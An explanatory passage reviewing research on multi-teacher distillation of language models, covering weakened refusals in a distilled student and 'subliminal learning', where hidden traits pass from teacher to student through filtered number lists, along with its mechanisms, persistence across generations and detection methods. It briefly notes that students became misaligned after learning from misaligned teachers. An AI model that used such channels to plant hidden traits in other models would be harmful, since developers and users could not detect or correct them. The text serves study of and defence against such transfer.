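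Only one teacher scores each prompt, but the weights on the teachers also matter because all the domains share the student's parameters. Averaging the loss over tokens gives more weight to teachers whose domains have long replies. In this experiment, replies averaged 5,500 tokens for general reasoning prompts and 1,100 for perception prompts, so with equal numbers of prompts the reasoning teacher would get five times as much weight as the perception teacher. Liang and colleagues instead gave every teacher the same weight. Switching to the token average cut recovery to 61%. Giving a teacher more weight doesn't guarantee that the student learns more from it, since the business agent ended up below its starting score even though its specialist received the most weight.

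They also used a frozen copy of the merged starting model as an extra teacher, called a self teacher. It scored prompts that the original model already answered correctly, which discouraged the student from drifting. Without it, recovery fell to 61%. Liang and colleagues took these prompts from the specialists' own domains, so the experiment doesn't test behaviour outside them. They report that NVIDIA used the idea more broadly in Nemotron 3 Ultra, where an earlier version of the student supervised areas that no specialist covered. This preserves the earlier version's behaviour in those areas, including its mistakes.

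### Refusals after distillation

Most of these studies measured skills, not safety. KwaiKAT reports no safety results. Motif Technologies trained its chat teacher on both harmful and ordinary requests but included no safety test in its main evaluation. Kim et al. and Liang et al. compared students with teachers only on useful abilities.

Reflection AI measured refusals at each stage of Beam's training. Reinforcement learning made the alignment expert 8.3% more likely to refuse or redirect harmful requests than after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.5% less likely to comply with harmless ones. Distillation then partly reversed both changes, making the model 4.4% less likely to refuse or redirect harmful requests and 9.9% more likely to comply with harmless ones. The researchers saw the same pattern in earlier versions.

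The finished student refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If each percentage change is relative to the stage before, the alignment expert's rates were about 93% and 74%. The student was therefore less strict than the alignment expert on both kinds of request. Some developers would prefer the student, because it scored about 4 points lower on harmful requests but about 7 points higher on harmless ones.

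But the developers didn't choose this compromise through the routing. The alignment expert supervised every safety prompt, so a perfect student would have matched its rates. The student may have learned its teacher's behavior incompletely, as students often do, or training on coding and reasoning with the agentic expert may have weakened its refusals by changing the same parameters. Training a second student on the alignment expert alone would help to separate these explanations. If that student also refused less often than its teacher, the agentic expert could not be the whole cause.

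## Do teachers pass on traits absent from the training data?

A student can lose some of its teachers' habits, as Beam lost some of its alignment expert's refusals. It can also pick up traits that are never mentioned in its training text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a language model with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those numbers came to favour the same animal.

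Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every request, telling it to love wolves. Then they asked it to continue random lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They kept 10,000 replies.
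3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked this student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained "wolf".

The original model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time, and the best student with Qwen's default system prompt did so 50.4% of the time. When training and testing both used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

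*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original study removed 23% to 38% of the teachers' number lists. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and written reasoning, and some of their student models became misaligned after learning from misaligned teachers.

Filtering out words can't remove the signal, which is in the choice of numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that if we change the model's system prompt but not its weights, the expected loss on such data is lowest with the teacher's own prompt, so in principle the numbers identify the prompt. An approximate search for that prompt recovered the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

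### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same parameters as their teacher. Suppose training has moved the teacher by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point. The student now takes one small gradient step to match the teacher's outputs on some input. If the matrix J gives the rate at which each output changes with each parameter, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, the student's step is then about

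η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, state the theorem in this way, as movement between sets of parameters. Vo and colleagues state it in terms of the teacher's training loss, which a small enough imitation step can't raise.

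A toy model has two parameters, u and v, that both start at 0. Its logit for paying a refund is 2u + v, and its output when it continues a list of numbers is u + v. Training the teacher to pay moves its parameters to (0.2, 0.1), which raises the logit to 0.5 and the number output to 0.3. A student trained only to match the teacher's number output moves to (0.15, 0.15). Its logit for paying rises to 0.45, nine tenths of the teacher's increase, without training on any refund requests. In another network, the logit for paying might be v − 2u, and training on the same teacher's numbers would lower it to −0.15.

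The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, that the teacher has stayed close to them, and that the student takes a single small step. It also doesn't guarantee any transfer. If the logit for paying were u − v, training the teacher to pay would leave its number output unchanged, and the student would have nothing to learn. The theorem compares two sets of parameters, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, as in the wolf experiment.

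### How much the shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied this more closely in small models whose training histories are public. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal and trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers under many settings. They also trained control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students.

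| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

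The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting point, but traits usually transfer through numbers far more weakly when they don't. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Ordinary prose may carry traits between models more easily. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan between model families.

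Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs in which the teacher and student had different base models. In 13 of the 30, the student's preference increased more with that teacher than with one built on the student's own base model.

Here the trait is absent from the text but present in the training signal, because the teacher assigns a probability to "bear" at every position. In one version, the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Removing animal names from that loss sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained between copies of the same model.

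### A vector, a gradient or an adapter?

By 2026, researchers had proposed several explanations of how the student acquires the trait. According to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the student learns a steering vector. They measured the average change that a prompt about loving cats, for example, made to the teacher's activations. When they removed this change while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference for cats. When they added the change without the prompt, the student still acquired the preference. Reversing the student's shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

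The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the vector never made the original model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred. But Tang and colleagues found that this kind of prediction added nothing detectable once they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal. The removal experiments are better evidence because they change the vector itself.

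In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the one-step argument still holds over many training steps. Their teacher was a small network that classified handwritten digits and had three spare outputs that its training did not use. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

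The gradient for matching the spare outputs was almost unrelated to the gradient for recognising digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, so the small effects added up. When the researchers removed the shared component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs equally well. A milder remedy, which held the student near its starting outputs early in training, left accuracy at 49%.

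These two explanations are compatible, since one describes how training moves the student and the other describes what the student has learned by the end. Blank and colleagues found that the gradients from a cat-loving teacher's numbers have a small component along the steering vector, which fits both explanations.

Nief and colleagues instead call the effect an artifact of low-rank adapters. In their tests it rose and then fell as the adapter's rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt: a student trained under the ChatGPT prompt and tested under Qwen's default prompt answered "wolf" about 1% of the time. Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of optimisers that scale each parameter's step separately.

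Later experiments count against the stronger claim. Tang and colleagues produced the effect using full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, although in a model with only 160 million parameters. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, reports it at every adapter rank and under full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from number lists that had not passed it to ordinary students. They also produced the effect in some models that had not shown it with the usual adapters, by training only the vectors that represent tokens. The signal can be in the data even when a particular training method doesn't pick it up. Low-rank adapters seem to make transfer easier, but a developer can't rule it out by training all the weights.

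### Two favourite colours

A student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much each possible answer gained in log-probability, and in 678 of 900 cases another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. A teacher that preferred vermilion raised its student's log-probability for "vermilion" by 0.16 nats and for "red" by 10.89. These gains are relative, so a rare answer can gain a lot and still be rare. For example, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a gain of 4.6 nats. Even so, a test for only the teacher's exact trait could miss what the student has learned.

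Zhao and Zhong also prompted single teachers to love two colours at once. They compared how the prompts changed the model's activations, then picked 50 pairs of colours whose prompts shifted the activations in similar directions and 50 whose prompts shifted them in opposing directions. They trained a separate student for each pair, and a control student whose teacher had been told that it loved two colours but not which ones.

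| | Similar directions | Opposed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two colours' gains | 3.05 nats | 5.38 nats |
| Pairs with one colour above the control and one below | 22% | 58% |

One colour usually gained while the other lost, whereas both would have stayed near the control if opposed traits simply cancelled. This may be because the two shifts are rarely the same size. If one colour moves the activations by 3 in some direction and the other by −2, the teacher's numbers carry a shift of 1, which favours the first colour. Zhao and Zhong did not test this explanation.

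### Ten generations of students

Developers also train models on the outputs of models that were themselves students. Vo and colleagues built three such chains, each starting with a Qwen model fine-tuned on 90 examples to favour owls. This model produced 30,000 number lists, and they used the lists that passed a filter for digits and punctuation to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy produced the lists for training the next, and so on for ten generations.

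The starting models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. After the first students, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per generation. Ten generations are too few to show whether it would reach zero.

The trait lasted longer inside the network. The researchers measured how far each student's activations had shifted toward those of the owl-loving teachers in the other two chains. In the tenth generation, this shift was still about 58% of the teacher's own. When they removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but the shift remained positive on every question. Adding a student's average shift to the original model's activations made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt.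 A developer who tests a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore wrongly conclude that the trait has gone.

The decay rate may not apply to other chains, because the researchers chose two of the three starting models for having many replies that passed the filter. Across eight teachers trained in the same way, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Every student also started from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one model keeps training on successive generations of data.

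### Several teachers with different traits

No study seems to have trained one student on several teachers that each carry a different hidden trait, so the combined effect can only be inferred. Vo and colleagues list mixing sources as an open question, and Zhao and Zhong gave both colours to the same teacher. The nearest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who mixed a biased teacher's data with unrelated data. Their search identified the trait in every mixture that still changed the student's behaviour, but there was only one trait to find.

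The specialists in multi-teacher on-policy distillation usually share a base model with the student, and traits transfer through numbers most strongly under that condition. The specialists also train the student in much the same way as the bear-loving teachers did, so a hidden trait in one specialist would plausibly reach the student.

But the one-step guarantee does not extend to several teachers. A teacher's contribution to the step can't point away from that teacher, but it can point away from the others. In the model with two parameters, suppose a second teacher has learned to refuse refunds and has moved twice as far as the first in the opposite direction, to (−0.4, −0.2). Its number output is −0.6. A student trained equally on both teachers' numbers settles at an output of −0.15, and its logit for paying falls to −0.225, close to the average of the teachers' logits, −0.25. The student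 ends up further from the first teacher than when it started. If both teachers had picked up the same trait, perhaps from a shared reward model, neither would dilute the other's. Real networks are not linear, so these traits might combine quite differently in them.

Existing ways of finding an unknown trait may also work less well with several teachers. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of a model on many datasets from one teacher, then look for the weight change most consistent across the copies, since skills vary from task to task while the trait does not. If each specialist teacher teaches only its own domain, its hidden trait will appear only in that domain's update, and the method will treat it as a skill.

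Egan and colleagues also describe a defence by Narang and colleagues. When several datasets cover the same task and only a minority of them carry a trait, the defence suppresses that trait by consensus. It needs more than one source for each task, but developers often assign each task to a single specialist.
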